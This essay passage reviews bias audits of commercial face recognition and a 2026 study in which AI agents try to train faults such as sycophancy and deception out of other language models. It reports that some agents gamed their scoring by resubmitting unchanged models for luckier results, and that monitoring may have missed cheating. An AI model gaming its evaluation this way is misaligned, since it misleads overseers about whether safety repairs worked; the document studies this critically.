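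This is suggestive, but the study had no proper control group. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Amazon's overall error in 2018 was lower than IBM's or Megvii's had been a year earlier, and face recognition was advancing quickly everywhere. A commentary in Communications of the ACM says the study does not prove that the audits caused the response, but notes that Microsoft described changing its training data and testing practices so that its software would work comparably across skin tones and genders. The timing, the pattern of improvement and Microsoft's account make it likely that the audit had some effect. Five companies are too few to show how large the effect was, or whether an audit without press coverage would have had the same effect.

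A repair can also fix only part of a problem. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Dooley and colleagues tested whether products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google could detect faces in blurred or otherwise degraded photographs. The products generally made more errors on people who were older, looked masculine or had darker skin. The result shows that passing one audit is weak evidence about uses the audit didn't cover. It doesn't show that the earlier repairs had stopped working, because those were for gender classification, which is a different task.

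IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that inferred gender. Making the software more accurate would not have satisfied critics who thought companies shouldn't sell it.

### Automated repairs to language models

AI systems have begun to do some of this repair work themselves, which makes it more important to check whether a repair succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to run "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that try to train faults out of other language models. The ten faults included sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and built on one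 another's results for up to 48 hours.

The researchers scored each method on three to five public benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. This prevents an agent from succeeding by making the model good at only one test.

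They also checked for side effects and overfitting. A method failed if the model became significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that measured the same fault and that the agents never saw. The chosen methods also reduced nearly all of the faults in longer test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

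The check for side effects was fairly lenient because it rejected a model only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's interval. A model that originally scored 70% on a 1,000-question test could drop by nearly six points and still pass. The researchers also warn that the methods may harm abilities they didn't measure, and they didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

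The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which the humans had submitted ideas. But the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best attempt biases the agents' figure upwards, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

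A monitoring program, followed by a closer review, found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent wrote that it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. The researchers excluded all 39. The monitor's results don't show how many cases of cheating it missed.

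In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired model scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Petri produced both the score the agent was trying to raise and the final result.

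All ten faults already had tests, but in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't reliably judge the results of much alignment research. An automated researcher could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and the developer would release the next model wrongly believing it was safe.
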